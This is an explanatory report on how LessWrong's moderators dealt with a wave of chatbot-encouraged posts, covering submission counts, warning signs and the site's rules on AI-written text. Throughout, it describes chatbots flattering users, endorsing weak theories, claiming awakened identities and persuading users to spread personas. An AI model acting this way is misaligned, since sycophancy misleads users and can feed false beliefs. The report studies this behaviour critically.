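# How LessWrong's moderators handled posts that chatbots had encouraged, and the rules on AI-written text that followed

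## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and how a first post is reviewed

LessWrong is an online forum for discussing human reasoning and artificial intelligence. From early 2025, its moderators reported a stream of submissions from newcomers who had worked out a grand theory with a chatbot, or who believed that the chatbot had become conscious while they talked to it. The chatbot had usually praised the idea and often written much of the text. The moderators rejected most of these posts, and doing so led them to consider more broadly how a public forum should handle machine-written text. They adopted a policy in March 2025 and replaced most of it in March 2026.

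The chatbots involved, including ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. In *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, JustisMills (2025) gives the example of a model that is given the words "chili recipe" and continues with chowder and corn recipes and a page number, because that is what often follows those words on a cooking site. Developers therefore train the model further to answer as one consistent character and in ways that people rate highly. Models trained this way often show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, whether or not it is true. JustisMills includes an exchange from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in which a user told a version of ChatGPT that it was too agreeable, and it agreed.

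Such conversations lead to two kinds of submission. In an awakening claim, a user reports that a chatbot has become conscious or taken on a new identity through their talks. In a breakthrough claim, a user reports a major new theory or discovery, developed with a chatbot that vouched for it. Many posts make both claims.

### One team, two sites

Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote about 700 blog posts on how to reason well, known as the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong for the people who liked them. The site's regulars still expect writers to know the main ideas, attach probabilities to their beliefs and drop a position when the evidence goes against it. According to a 2024 copy of LessWrong's guide for new users, Yudkowsky also had an ulterior motive, which was his hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. The team that now runs the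 site describes its own motives similarly, as mostly a wish to see powerful AI turn out well. Someone with a new theory of AI therefore has a clear reason to post it there. Well before the first policy on machine-written text, the team had raised its bar for newcomers who write about AI, because public interest in AI was already bringing in more of these newcomers than the team could advise one by one.

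The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a place for researchers to discuss how to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values. An independent board, mostly representatives of research organisations in the field, oversees major decisions. The two sites share code, a database and user accounts, according to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*. Anything posted on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote any LessWrong post or comment to the forum.

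The Alignment Forum had only 50 to 100 such members in 2021, and the team did not expect the number to grow quickly. Working on alignment professionally does not qualify someone for membership. The team is likely to offer it only after several existing members have been excited by a person's work, partly because members act as curators as well as authors. The application form says that the forum accepts very few new members and suggests posting to LessWrong instead. An administrator quoted the form in a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* and added that the team does not answer applications but consults them when it next decides whom to invite.

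Non-members can still submit posts to the AI Alignment Forum. According to the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, a submission joins a review queue, the team decides within three days, and rejected authors get an explanation of at least one sentence. Whatever the team decides, everyone can read the text on LessWrong immediately. This can hardly be true for a complete newcomer, because LessWrong holds a first post until a moderator has looked at it. The sites share accounts, so LessWrong's check presumably comes first.

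The Alignment Forum has no rule of its own on AI-written text in the places where an author would look for one. The FAQ and the notice to non-members contain none. The forum's about page, the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, had none in November 2026, and the team still used that page to refer questions about moderation to the LessWrong FAQ. The reports of chatbot-encouraged posts and the rules that followed all come from LessWrong's team. They reach the Alignment Forum through the shared site, because an outsider's post goes through LessWrong on its way there and a member's post appears on LessWrong as soon as it goes up. The forum may never have needed a separate rule because so few people can post directly.

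### From submission to decision

LessWrong shows newcomers a warning before they write a first post, which it compares to a university application. The site says the post should make its main point clear within a couple of paragraphs, along with the best argument for it and why it matters to this audience. Authors should also answer well-known counterarguments, and wait to post fiction or poetry until readers have upvoted some of their ordinary posts. The standard is higher still for posts about AI, which the team explains by saying that it would like to offer each person guidance but does not have the time.

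When Raemon, one of the moderators, asked for comments on this wording in 2023, a reader objected that mentioning an application would make people spend too long polishing and put off posting. Another asked whether that was the intention. Raemon partly agreed with the objection, because the people who read such warnings most carefully may also be the most likely to have written something good. By then the warning had been up for a week, with no obvious fall in the number of people submitting. In the guide for new users, the team similarly admits that those who most need the advice are the most likely to ignore it. A notice like this deters conscientious people but does little to stop an author whose chatbot has already called the work important.

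The post then waits in a queue, which the moderators usually clear in the morning. In mid-2025, Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, that about thirty users were usually waiting. Software now screens posts first. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) describes how the team relies on Pangram, a detector that scores how likely a text is to have come from a language model. A post that scores above a set threshold goes no further, and a moderator judges the rest. LessWrong tells newcomers that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. The criteria are mostly ordinary features of good argument, such as a clear opening, some knowledge of what others have written on the topic, and signs that the author has considered where the argument might fail. Many posts would therefore have been rejected even if chatbots did not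 exist. Authors who are unsure can use the monthly open threads, which have a much lower bar and where anyone can ask whether the site already has something on an idea.

If the moderator approves the post, it goes live, but moderators watch the author's next few submissions before they give what the guide calls a more "full approval". A new account can make three comments a day and one post a week, and the comment limit rises as the user earns karma.

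Karma is the site's score of votes. Readers vote a post or comment up if they want to see more of its kind and down if they want less, and votes from users with a good record count for more. Comments also have a second vote for agreement, so readers can reward a well-made argument even if they reject its conclusion. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score. Moderators use karma mainly to spot problems. A user whose total falls below zero, or who collects several downvoted submissions in a row, automatically goes back under review. If the trouble continues, moderators can move from a warning to a limit on how often the user may post, then a temporary ban, and finally a permanent one.

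On LessWrong, "new" describes a user's status more than how long they have been on the site. A footnote to the site's March 2026 policy defines approved users as those whose content goes live without further review by the administrators. This excludes everyone who has never posted or commented, and a smaller number of people who have. In the same announcement, the team admitted that it had applied its first policy on AI text mostly consistently to new users but "very inconsistently" to existing ones. It also extended automatic rejection to approved users' posts, so software now checks these posts before they go live, though no moderator has to.

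When moderators reject a post, they attach a rejection reason, which is a standard label with an explanation. The text goes on a public page so that, according to the guide, people can double-check their decisions. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* lists rejected posts and comments, deleted comments with the name of whoever deleted them, and users under a posting limit. In a copy from mid-2025, seven of the ten rejected posts at the top have the label for work that an LLM generated or heavily assisted. One more is labelled "Not obviously not Language Model", and the other two are labelled as difficult to evaluate, with possible warning signs.

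Few forums let outsiders inspect their rejections like this, which helps them check whether the moderators are being fair. But the page shows only the opening lines of each post and a stock label instead of the moderator's reasoning, so a reader can see that a post looks machine-written without learning why it was rejected. Authors are also only partly anonymous, because the team removes the username but leaves the text unchanged, and at least one author in that copy had signed the post in its first lines.

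### The people

Oliver Habryka runs the team and is an administrator of both sites. The log records comments that Habryka deleted, and in the discussion under the March 2026 policy, Habryka rules on most of the hard cases users raise. Raemon, whose profile lists the role "team member / moderator", has helped organise LessWrong since 2011 and wrote the first widely read reports of the chatbot posts. RobertM, also on the team, compiled the monthly count of those posts. Jimrandomh, a developer of the site, worked on the editor that came with the 2026 policy. Ruby, another team member, later tested the detector on old LessWrong posts.

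The moderators do not all agree. Raemon replied to the 2026 policy with what Raemon called a "somewhat-dissenting-mod-opinion", and was more worried than Habryka and RobertM that machine-written text would corrode the site's culture. Jimrandomh thought the marking of such text was too faint to notice.

JustisMills and eggsyntax both wrote advice for rejected authors, as users of the site and not as moderators. JustisMills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* because Raemon had publicly asked for an essay that moderators could point people to.

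### Main events, March 2025 to December 2026

Where an entry reads "by", the text appeared on or before that date.

- By 27 March 2025: LessWrong publishes its first policy on LLM writing. An archived copy from April does not yet contain a ban on AI text by first-time writers.
- By 11 July 2025: Raemon reports a daily run of awakening claims and asks for an essay that might talk their authors round. JustisMills publishes one.
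- 2 September 2025: eggsyntax publishes a companion essay for people with breakthrough claims.
- By 3 November 2025: a user named Tsvi argues in an essay that LLM-written text is not testimony, meaning that no one stands behind it as a report of what they think. The team later draws on the argument for its second policy.
- Early 2026: Raemon finds that awakening claims have become much rarer and that plausible-looking machine-learning experiments, done with a chatbot's help, have taken their place.
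- March 2026: LessWrong announces its second policy. LLM output must go into labelled blocks, and automatic rejection now covers approved users.
- Later in 2026: Raemon describes a newer sort of request, from users whose chatbot has told them that it must speak to its creators.
- By August 2026: the team has added two notes to the page of the 2025 policy. One sends readers to the newer rules, though the old section on posts by AI agents stays in force. The other bars first-time writers from using any AI text output in their submissions.
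- 7 December 2026: Ruby still links to the March 2026 announcement as the site's LLM policy.

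## How many such posts arrived

In July 2025 Raemon, a moderator, estimated from an impression of the queue that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Later in the same thread, Raemon checked a table that RobertM had made for another discussion and found that the average for the previous month was lower, at about 8 a day. The average had once been below 1 a day, so even the lower figure was at least an eightfold rise.

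### Reconciling the figures from mid-2025

Eight posts a day comes to 240 in June. RobertM then reminded Raemon that the table left out comments, which added another 80 that month. The total was 320 submissions, or nearly 11 a day, at the bottom of Raemon's original range. The number of people was probably smaller, since a newcomer can submit a post and several comments.

Raemon was still puzzled, because the problem looked much worse from the queue. The morning queue held about 30 users, and quite often 60. Raemon felt that the team rejected more than half of them, and probably more than three quarters, for machine-written text. If each morning's queue held one day's arrivals, rejecting three quarters of 30 users a day would make about 675 rejections a month, nearly three times the number of posts in the table.

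The most likely explanation, which Raemon offered, is that moderators often put the work off because it is tedious, so the users pile up. If 30 users gather over two days, that is 15 a day, and three quarters of 15 is about 11, which matches the table once the comments are added. At that rate, a queue of 60 would take four days to build up. The figures therefore agree if the team cleared the queue about every other day, though nobody in the thread said how often it did. Moderators also remember a queue like this as longer than it usually is, because they see it when they finally deal with it, after it has grown.

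Raemon also suspected that the impression combined several groups of users. The first estimate concerned people who had discovered something in a chatbot, while the three quarters covered everyone rejected for machine-written text. The distinction seems to matter a good deal. Of the ten rejected posts at the top of the mid-2025 copy of LessWrong's moderation log, perhaps four are about something the author found in conversations with a chatbot, judging by their opening lines. The others include a plan for a new economic system, a theory that time has three dimensions, and an argument that consciousness explains quantum measurement. Ten posts are far too few to give a rate, but if RobertM's table included everything that moderators rejected as machine-written, the posts Raemon first described were only some of the 8 a day.

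The number soon changed as people repeated it. *Asking for a Friend (AI Research Protocols)*, a LessWrong post from the same July, took Raemon's estimate to mean 10 cases a month, a thirtieth of the low end of the original estimate. By early 2026 Raemon remembered the estimate as 15 to 20 a day, about twice what the table had shown. The best figures for June 2025 are RobertM's 8 posts a day and 80 comments over the month, because they came from a count.

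### Later figures from the team

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, published more figures in its December 2025 appeal for donations. A chart of rejected posts per month shows a jump in March 2025, which Lightcone attributes to the release of a very sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The amount of new content had more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's policy on AI text. The number of visitors had not quite doubled over the year, so a larger readership does not by itself explain the increase. To keep up, the team rebuilt its moderation software, which cut the time spent on processing by about 40%.

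The caption may be right about GPT-4o, but LessWrong also adopted its first policy on LLM writing in March 2025, and a stricter rule leads to more rejections even if the submissions stay the same. The policy may have come as late as 27 March, so it can hardly explain much of that month's total, but it could explain more of the later totals. Some of the rise must have come before the policy, since LessWrong said it adopted one because it was seeing more posts and comments that looked machine-written.

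A more general weakness of rejection counts is that moderators can change how strict they are. In *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator argued that the right standard depends on how many new people are arriving. Until then the team had often approved weak but earnest posts and downvoted them. The public log of rejections is part of a different approach, announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, in which moderators turn some first submissions away with an explanation. If a team raises its standard because more people are arriving, rejections will grow faster than submissions. The eightfold rise in RobertM's table may therefore overstate the growth in such posts, but their number probably did grow.

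Comparisons between the periods before and after March 2026 are even less reliable. That month, LessWrong extended automatic rejection to approved users and lowered the detector score at which its software rejects a post. These changes would have made the log grow even if people had kept submitting the same things.

Raemon reported that awakening claims fell in early 2026 and that chatbot-assisted experiments replaced them, but gave no number for either. Later requests came from users who said their chatbot wanted to reach its creators, and Raemon had seen two of these in one week. That is far fewer than the 8 a day of June 2025, but it counts only one new kind of request, and the rest of the queue remained.

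### A critic's count from the log

Shortly before the March 2026 policy, a user who wanted posts judged by their content tried to measure the problem by searching the public log for "LLM Writing". A moderator had urged the user to look at the rejected posts before arguing for unmarked AI text. The user found about 12 manual rejections in six months, along with many more automatic ones. The site had accepted 507 posts in February alone, so the user suggested that manual rejections for LLM writing came to less than 1% of posts.

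Twelve rejections in six months is 2 a month, or about 0.4% of 507. That count includes only posts a moderator labelled by hand after software had let them through, and by then the software was making most of the rejections. If it had caught every machine-written post, the count would have been zero, however many people sent in.

The moderators' manual count of 12 does not show how many posts arrived, because it also depends on the share that software caught. If posts had kept arriving at the June 2025 rate of 240 a month, there would have been 1,440 over six months, and software that caught just over 99% of them would have left 12 for the moderators. If only a tenth as many had arrived, 144 in all, software that caught about 92% would also have left 12.

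The search words may also have missed some manual rejections. In the mid-2025 copy of the log, the standard label for machine-written work does not contain the phrase "LLM Writing", and moderators had given three of the ten posts other labels. The page also loads only a few entries until the reader asks for more, and a browser can search only the loaded entries.

The count shows that by early 2026 the moderators seldom rejected a post by hand under that label, which suggests that the software was handling most of the obvious cases. The remaining cases were not necessarily easy, and Raemon said the team had disagreed about whether a couple of the newer experiments were legitimate.

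To measure the inflow, someone would have to count every submission on the day it arrived, including comments and automatic rejections, and count the authors separately. The team could then sort a random sample from each month using one fixed definition. Running the current detector over older submissions would help to distinguish changes in what people sent from changes in the rule, but not completely, since a detector may recognise the style of some models better than others.

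### Where the chatbots sent people

LessWrong received 8 of these posts a day partly because chatbots were recommending the site. A user in Raemon's thread suspected this and spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post this kind of material. Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and a free chatbot on the site DeepAI all suggested LessWrong. Every list the user got included it, and ChatGPT once recommended the Alignment Forum as well.

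This was a quick check, and the user presented it as one. The user held some of the conversations in private browser windows, but held others while logged in to an account where LessWrong had come up before, which could have influenced the answers. The user also didn't compare the results with those for other requests, and a chatbot might name LessWrong to anyone who wants to discuss AI at length, whether or not they believe they have awakened something. Appearing on a list is also weak evidence of how many people go on to visit the site.

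There is other evidence, however, that chatbots were sending people to LessWrong. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, which JustisMills wrote that July, describes a typical case in which the chatbot had recommended posting on LessWrong specifically. In December Lightcone said that language models were directing hundreds to thousands of people to the site every day, as one of the best places to talk about AI. Nearly all of them must have been doing something other than posting grand theories, since even if only 200 people a day came this way, 11 submissions would be about 5% of that number.

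A proper version of the test would put the same questions to each chatbot many times, from fresh accounts, and record where LessWrong came in each list. Some questions should come from people with an ordinary essay about AI, and others from people with a poem or a theory of physics. The test should also include questions asked at the end of a long conversation about awakening, because the chatbot's advice there may differ from its advice in a new conversation. To learn what this test can't show, LessWrong could ask new users how they heard of the site.

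### From one queue to everyone else

Readers of Raemon's thread almost immediately began to extrapolate. One reasoned that if LessWrong alone had 10 to 20 such people a day, the heavy chatbot users who already seemed to be getting worse at thinking might be among the better cases. This reader was ready to consider that people should avoid chatbots until someone understood their effects on human minds. Another reader, citing the test of recommendations, replied that one could not simply scale up from the size of LessWrong's readership. The first reader accepted this as a mild reason for optimism.

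The number of these posts that one forum receives is consistent with very different totals across the internet, depending on how authors choose where to post. As an invented example, a forum might have 1% of all forum traffic and receive 10 of these posts a day. If authors choose forums in proportion to traffic, there are 1,000 such posts a day across the internet. If chatbots send half of the authors to that one forum, there are only 20.

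The count may also be too low, because most people who have such a conversation presumably never post about it. Another commenter noted that only about 1 to 10% of a website's users post anything, and guessed that the true number of people was between 10 and 10,000 times the number who posted on LessWrong, most likely about 100 times. The posting rate alone supports a factor of 10 to 100. At 8 posts a day, that gives 80 to 800 people a day, while the commenter's full range goes up to 80,000. People whose chatbot has told them that the world needs to hear from them may also post at a different rate from ordinary users.

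Reports from the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, give some idea of whether LessWrong was unusual. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader describes days with 15 to 20 posts, largely by brand-new users, and believes that most of the long and complicated ones are entirely machine-written. One commenter looked through the same feed and could not see the problem. Sarah Cheng, writing on behalf of the moderators in *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies*, also reported more new users posting a lot of weaker AI-generated content, but gave no count.

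The EA Forum figure of 15 to 20 isn't comparable to Raemon's 10 to 20. It covers everything that appeared on the site in a day, including good posts by regulars, and the forum labels and leaves up many machine-written posts that LessWrong would reject. The two sites also share many interests, so a chatbot that recommends one may well recommend the other. The reader also suspected that some of the accounts were bots that had signed up and posted on their own. If so, some of these posts had no person behind them, deluded or merely hopeful, and the number of posts is an even weaker guide to how many people chatbots have misled.

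A better estimate would need similar counts from a range of forums, including some that chatbots rarely suggest, and a check on how many of the posters were people. It would still miss people who never post their discoveries. Researchers could include them by surveying chatbot users or randomly sampling conversations, but the developers hold most of the conversations.

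## How to recognise the posts

The fullest lists of warning signs are in the advice that JustisMills and eggsyntax wrote for authors. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* opens with five experiences typical of people with an awakening claim. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) gives six signs of a breakthrough claim. LessWrong's moderators added a shorter description in the rejection reasons.

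The intended reader matters because eggsyntax asks people who match some of the signs only to test their idea further, so a false alarm does them little harm. A moderator who wrongly rejects a post on the same evidence can do more harm. Many of the signs also concern the conversation with the chatbot that led to the post, which moderators can't see.

### What the lists contain

In an awakening claim, the chatbot has usually chosen a name for itself, often Nova, and expressed gratitude or spiritual bliss about its new identity. It may also express a desire to tell the world about the experience. Some users have developed a new AI alignment framework with the chatbot, which according to JustisMills often involves evolution or recursion (a process that takes its own output as input). eggsyntax finds breakthrough claims most often in physics, mathematics, AI, computer science, cryptography and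 the study of consciousness, and many combine several of these fields. LessWrong's rejection reason for machine-written work also mentions conversations that are supposed to demonstrate something about the chatbot, and new concepts that are supposed to explain how LLMs work.

The keywords on eggsyntax's list are "recursive", "evolutionary", "fractal", "complexity", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence", often alongside terms the author has invented. The moderators also mention recursiveness and emergence, and add sentience and consciousness. All of these words have ordinary technical uses, and someone writing about AI may well need several of them. They are better evidence when the author never defines them and the argument would be the same without them. In a comment under the essay, eggsyntax describes many of the theories as sets of vague claims, with terms used too loosely to describe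 anything definite about the world. Some add quantities in different units, which is like adding a level of meaning to the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

The author usually has not published peer-reviewed research in the field. The conversation has lasted more than eight turns, or the chatbot has a memory of earlier conversations, and the chatbot may have written code or expressed the idea mathematically. It has often praised the author as well as the idea. Some chatbots assure users that they are not crazy, or treat users' doubts as a sign that the theory is right. JustisMills adds that the chatbot may describe a special relationship with the user and say that the user was among the first to understand. Moderators learn about any of this only if the author mentions it, though many authors do.

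The posts often read like manifestos, with a grand title, many headings and a note about how the author used AI. In one post from the mid-2025 copy of LessWrong's moderation log, the author promises a diagnosis, a vision and pathways for civilisation, and explains that ChatGPT helped with editing and summarising but that the core arguments and conclusions are their own. According to JustisMills, so many weak manifestos carry this kind of disclaimer that readers no longer give anyone the benefit of the doubt, even though some of the authors are probably right. The disclaimer shows a moderator that a chatbot was involved, but it is poor evidence of who did the thinking, because an author who has talked to a chatbot for weeks may no longer know which ideas came from the chatbot.

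### Five rejected posts

Five posts from the public log show how unevenly these features appear. *A Unique Human-AI Coevolution* describes several days of building trust and simulated affection with ChatGPT, including one 11-hour session. A mid-2025 entry, of which only the opening is public, presents a GPT-based system meant to expose bias through recursion. *Created a new ethical framework* derives ethics from objective truth, set theory and biology. *A Direct Petition from Claude 3.5* relays a message in which Claude asks its developer, Anthropic, for some continuity between conversations. *Five headlines that died* explains why the author's machine-learning experiment could not have worked.

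| Post | Awakening or grand theory | Listed vocabulary | What the chatbot did | Author claims the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Unique Human-AI Coevolution* | Close to an awakening claim | "Coevolution" and invented terms | Took part in the project and prepared the post | No |
| System built on GPT | Unclear from the opening | "Recursion" | Ran the system | Not in the opening |
| *Created a new ethical framework* | Grand theory | None | Wrote up the framework and tested it | Yes |
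| *A Direct Petition from Claude 3.5* | Awakening | "Emergence" | Asked the user to deliver a message | No |
| *Five headlines that died* | Neither | None | Drafted the text, caught some errors and made others | Yes |

Vocabulary is a poor way to recognise the posts in this small set. The ethical framework uses none of the keywords, and the short post that introduces it looks like the author's own informal prose. The recognisable sign is the report that the framework has survived "stress tests" by Gemini, Claude and GPT, which is the chatbot endorsement that eggsyntax describes. The system built on GPT uses a keyword, yet the moderators gave it the milder label for posts that are difficult to evaluate.

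The coevolution post begins with ChatGPT's offer of a final version formatted for LessWrong, which the author pasted in with the rest. This is the clearest evidence in any of the five posts, and it is on neither list. Leftovers like this prove that a chatbot produced the text, but only careless authors leave them in.

All five posts were rejected, so they can't show how often approved posts have the same features. Neither essay reports a comparison of approved and rejected posts, so we don't know how many good posts the lists would flag. Moderators could find out by having someone mark the features in a mix of approved and rejected first posts without knowing which were approved.

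### What ordinary weak posts have in common with them

LessWrong has a separate label for low-quality or introductory posts about AI, and theories developed with a chatbot generally fail to meet the same ordinary standards of argument. A reader who had gone through the rejected posts commented on eggsyntax's essay that many present a clever idea without showing that it solves a problem anyone else has. Another commenter, who reviews conference papers, said that they often see submissions that are correct but uninteresting, and that the review form usually has a box for them.

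Grand theories are also much older than chatbots. One commenter under the essay recalled once believing they had settled P versus NP, a famous question in computer science. They thought they had found a way to turn very hard problems into easy ones, and realised only later that the easy problems were not equivalent to the originals. The commenter explained crackpots as people who get excited about an idea whose flaw they can't see and tell everyone before looking for the flaw. eggsyntax agreed that this matters but thought chatbots had greatly increased the number of people who believe they have a breakthrough, and offered tenfold as a wild guess.

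The chatbot's role distinguishes these posts from ordinary weak ones, which can also show great ambition, invented terms, no publications and little knowledge of the field. Authors cite the chatbot's approval as evidence, report what it felt or wanted, or submit text that it wrote. Moderators would reject most of these posts either way, but the distinction changes what they tell the author. A beginner with an ordinary weak post may only need to read more and try again. When LessWrong rejects a post as an "LLM sycophancy trap", it tells the author that such ideas are generally not a few steps away from being publishable.

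### The same pattern on other sites

Similar posts appeared elsewhere. *Existential Anomaly Detected*, on the EA Forum, describes an "abyssal awakening" in an AI and says that neither hallucination nor prompting can fully explain it. The post adds that its author has no institution, fame or title.

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, studied a much larger number of cases, mostly on Reddit. She read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts by hand, without AI assistance in case a model distorted the results. She also tried some of the prompts that users were sharing to awaken a chatbot. About half produced the right sort of persona (the character a chatbot plays), even on GPT-5, which these users considered less suitable.

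Lopez found almost no such accounts before January 2025, a few in the next months and a sudden rise at the start of April. A typical user first announced the awakened persona in a post with a short introduction by the user and a long manifesto by the chatbot. They then started a project, such as a forum, a treatise, a campaign for AI rights or a set of prompts for awakening more personas. By July the chatbot was writing almost every comment on some accounts. Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user and gets them to spread more personas like it. She thinks most are parasitic, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but adds that most cases don't involve psychosis, so a moderator has no grounds to diagnose the author of such a post.

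Some of Lopez's findings add to the lists. Spirals were a constant theme, and she considers alchemical symbols, especially triangles, a good sign of this kind of persona. None of the ten openings in LessWrong's mid-2025 log contains such a symbol, so the sign may be less useful there. She also found the authors much humbler than typical crackpots, and many added a disclaimer about how little they knew of the subject. One author in the LessWrong log also warns readers of a limited knowledge of AI. A modest post may therefore still claim a breakthrough.

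Lopez mainly blames a 27 March update to GPT-4o. LessWrong's own team, Lightcone, also attributed the March jump in rejected posts to a sycophantic GPT-4o, but that update came only a few days before the month ended, so it can't account for most of the jump.

The study has serious limits. Lopez was looking for accounts of this kind, so they would be somewhat alike even if chatbot users in general vary widely. She names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, so these may only describe the people who post in such forums. She argues that the themes mostly arose independently, citing users who were upset and suspected theft when they found that others had the same insights. But users would also complain if others really had copied them, and prompts for awakening personas were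 circulating widely.

In a long comment under the study, a reader objected that it says little about what the users believe, and compared it to an account of Christianity that describes how the texts spread but never mentions that Christians think they are true. Lopez replied that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostile attention. *Persona Parasitology* (2026) accepts the comparison with parasites but notes that people had so far used it mainly to describe the phenomenon, and examines what can be predicted from it.

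### How the posts changed

Lopez saw activity on Reddit decline in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. On LessWrong, machine-learning experiments replaced awakening claims in early 2026. The typical poster had spent months working on the experiments with ChatGPT. Some had switched off parts of a model to see what changed, which researchers call ablation. Others had altered the residual stream, the signal that passes from one layer to the next. Both are standard methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

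According to Raemon, these posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting or how it related to anything on the site. The posters often said that their degree was in another field and that they had made a good-faith effort to check the work.

The moderators' disagreements over such posts are hard to settle because the posts resemble real work by beginners. Raemon compared them to projects from MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, whose participants often write up something useful even when it isn't novel. The 2025 lists are little help because these posts use the field's own vocabulary and make modest claims. A moderator has to assess the experiment itself, which takes longer and requires knowledge of the methods.

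*Five headlines that died*, which was in the log by August 2026, shows how much a rejected post can differ from the earlier type. Its author wanted to know whether what a model works out from a description of a skill could be stored permanently in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. As a quick first test, the author copied the model's internal state from a run with the description into a run without it. On one skill this seemed to work 54.2% of the time, but the copied material had included the answer. Once the author fixed the error, the rate fell to 0%. A different edit that was known to work then also failed in the same setup, so the method could not have detected a success. The author concluded that the original idea remained untested.

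Raemon had complained that authors don't explain why their experiments matter, but this author does. The post shares only one listed feature with the 2025 posts, a note that the ideas are the author's and that Claude drafted the text. LessWrong's software automatically rejected it under a reason that by then covered any text an LLM had generated, assisted with or edited. The software also rejected *The AI remembers you, but the governance audit doesn't*, an essay about two published papers that opens without claiming an awakening or breakthrough. Many entries in the 2026 log may therefore contain nothing worse than machine-written prose, so it would be a mistake to treat the log as a collection of chatbot-induced delusions.

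Later in 2026, users who wanted to help Claude reach its creators usually submitted a philosophical treatise that they said Claude had written. Some named Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Posts of this type began somewhat earlier, since *A Direct Petition from Claude 3.5* was in the log by February.

Raemon was still fairly confident that these conversations were a new form of role-play that users had taken for real, and did not think the users should post freely on LessWrong. But Raemon felt worse about simply telling them not to worry and to stop posting machine-written text, partly because of their motive. People who made awakening claims in 2025 had seemed thrilled that something out of science fiction was happening to them, while the new users seemed to be in a strange situation and to want to do the right thing. The petition fits this description, since its author had first tried to email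 Anthropic's researchers. Raemon admitted that they had not talked much with the new group yet.

The other reason was that the claim might one day be true. Raemon thought it quite possible that some future model really would try to reach its developers, and that the change from role-play to a real attempt could be gradual. A moderator who was used to dismissing every such message might dismiss the first real one. When a reader suggested a separate website for these users, Raemon replied that they would probably reinforce each other's misunderstandings there.

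Raemon also offered a rough test. If a chatbot starts talking about its existence after the user has steered the conversation towards the nature of AI, that means little. If the user has asked it to build a web application and it suddenly says it has something to tell its creator, people should take that seriously, though not necessarily literally. By this test, *A Direct Petition from Claude 3.5* is weak evidence, because the user spent several hours creating what the post calls a "non-transactional" space for Claude before passing on the message.

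### Authors who match the description by accident

The most common innocent case is probably someone who writes in another language and has a chatbot translate the post. According to one LessWrong commenter, many people who post machine-written text on the site first wrote it in their native language. The translation comes out in the chatbot's style, so readers may conclude that the author has fallen for a chatbot's flattery. JustisMills sympathises with these authors but advises against machine translation on LessWrong, because broken English puts readers off less than prose that sounds like a chatbot, and recommends using a model only to correct obvious typos.

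A moderator who suspects that a post was translated could ask for the original. LessWrong's ban on AI text by first-time writers would still apply to a first post, but the moderator could give the author the right explanation. A post can involve another language and still fit the usual pattern. One of the ten rejected posts in the mid-2025 log has a title in Korean and English and presents a casebook of GPT's responses.

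One commenter suspected that policy and legal writing is at a disadvantage because it already resembles a chatbot's prose, and that editing with an LLM makes the resemblance stronger. In another thread, a reader thought parts of a post sounded a lot like LLM output, namely its title, which mentioned a framework and a blueprint for ethical AI, and a heading about addressing uncertainties. After reading more, the reader decided that a human had written most of the post. A busy moderator sees titles and headings first, and in this case they were misleading.

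Researchers who study whether AI could be conscious also need many of the suspicious words. In a comment on JustisMills's essay, someone from AE Studio, a company that works on this question, described an unpublished experiment on a model's deception-related features. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model said it had subjective experience, and when they activated them, it denied having any. JustisMills welcomed the research and replied that the essay does not rule out conscious AI, only the idea that a special conversation with an ordinary user brings it about. Other researchers could check AE Studio's result by repeating the experiment, whereas an awakening claim usually rests on what a chatbot told one person.

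## Why chatbots praise weak theories, and whether they can judge ideas

A chatbot may praise a weak theory because it is flattering the theory's author or because it cannot tell a weak theory from a strong one. These faults need different remedies, because a chatbot that stopped flattering people could still be a poor judge. JustisMills's essay of July 2025 mainly explains the flattery. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have since measured how well chatbots judge ideas.

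### How the praise arises

In *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, JustisMills explains that to predict how a text continues, a model has to pick up small clues in the wording about who is writing and what they want. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether it ever feels trapped has already revealed a good deal about the answer they hope for.

A model could use these clues to write a sceptical reply as easily as a flattering one. The bias towards flattery comes from later training, in which human evaluators, or other models used in their place, rate huge numbers of conversations. When a question has a known answer, developers can reward the correct one, and JustisMills partly credits this for the models' rapid progress in mathematics. Replies about a new theory of consciousness can't be checked against a known answer, so training rewards whatever people like to read.

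According to JustisMills, training teaches the model to infer what a particular user would like, rather than to use one style that pleases the average person. So the model plays a newly awakened AI for a user who writes like a spiritual seeker, even though most evaluators presumably have no special liking for talk of spiritual awakening. For a user who writes like a serious researcher, it plays the assistant in a film about that researcher's great success.

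Leading questions make the clues especially strong. JustisMills quotes a Reddit user who took it as a working hypothesis that the chatbot was conscious and asked questions that assumed so. The chatbot's replies made the same assumption. The user recognised the pattern only in hindsight, after a psychotic episode that began roughly a week after they first used the chatbot and lasted about a week and a half. They reported no personal or family history of mental illness. A single anonymous account can't establish what caused the episode, but the exchange it describes is the kind the explanation predicts.

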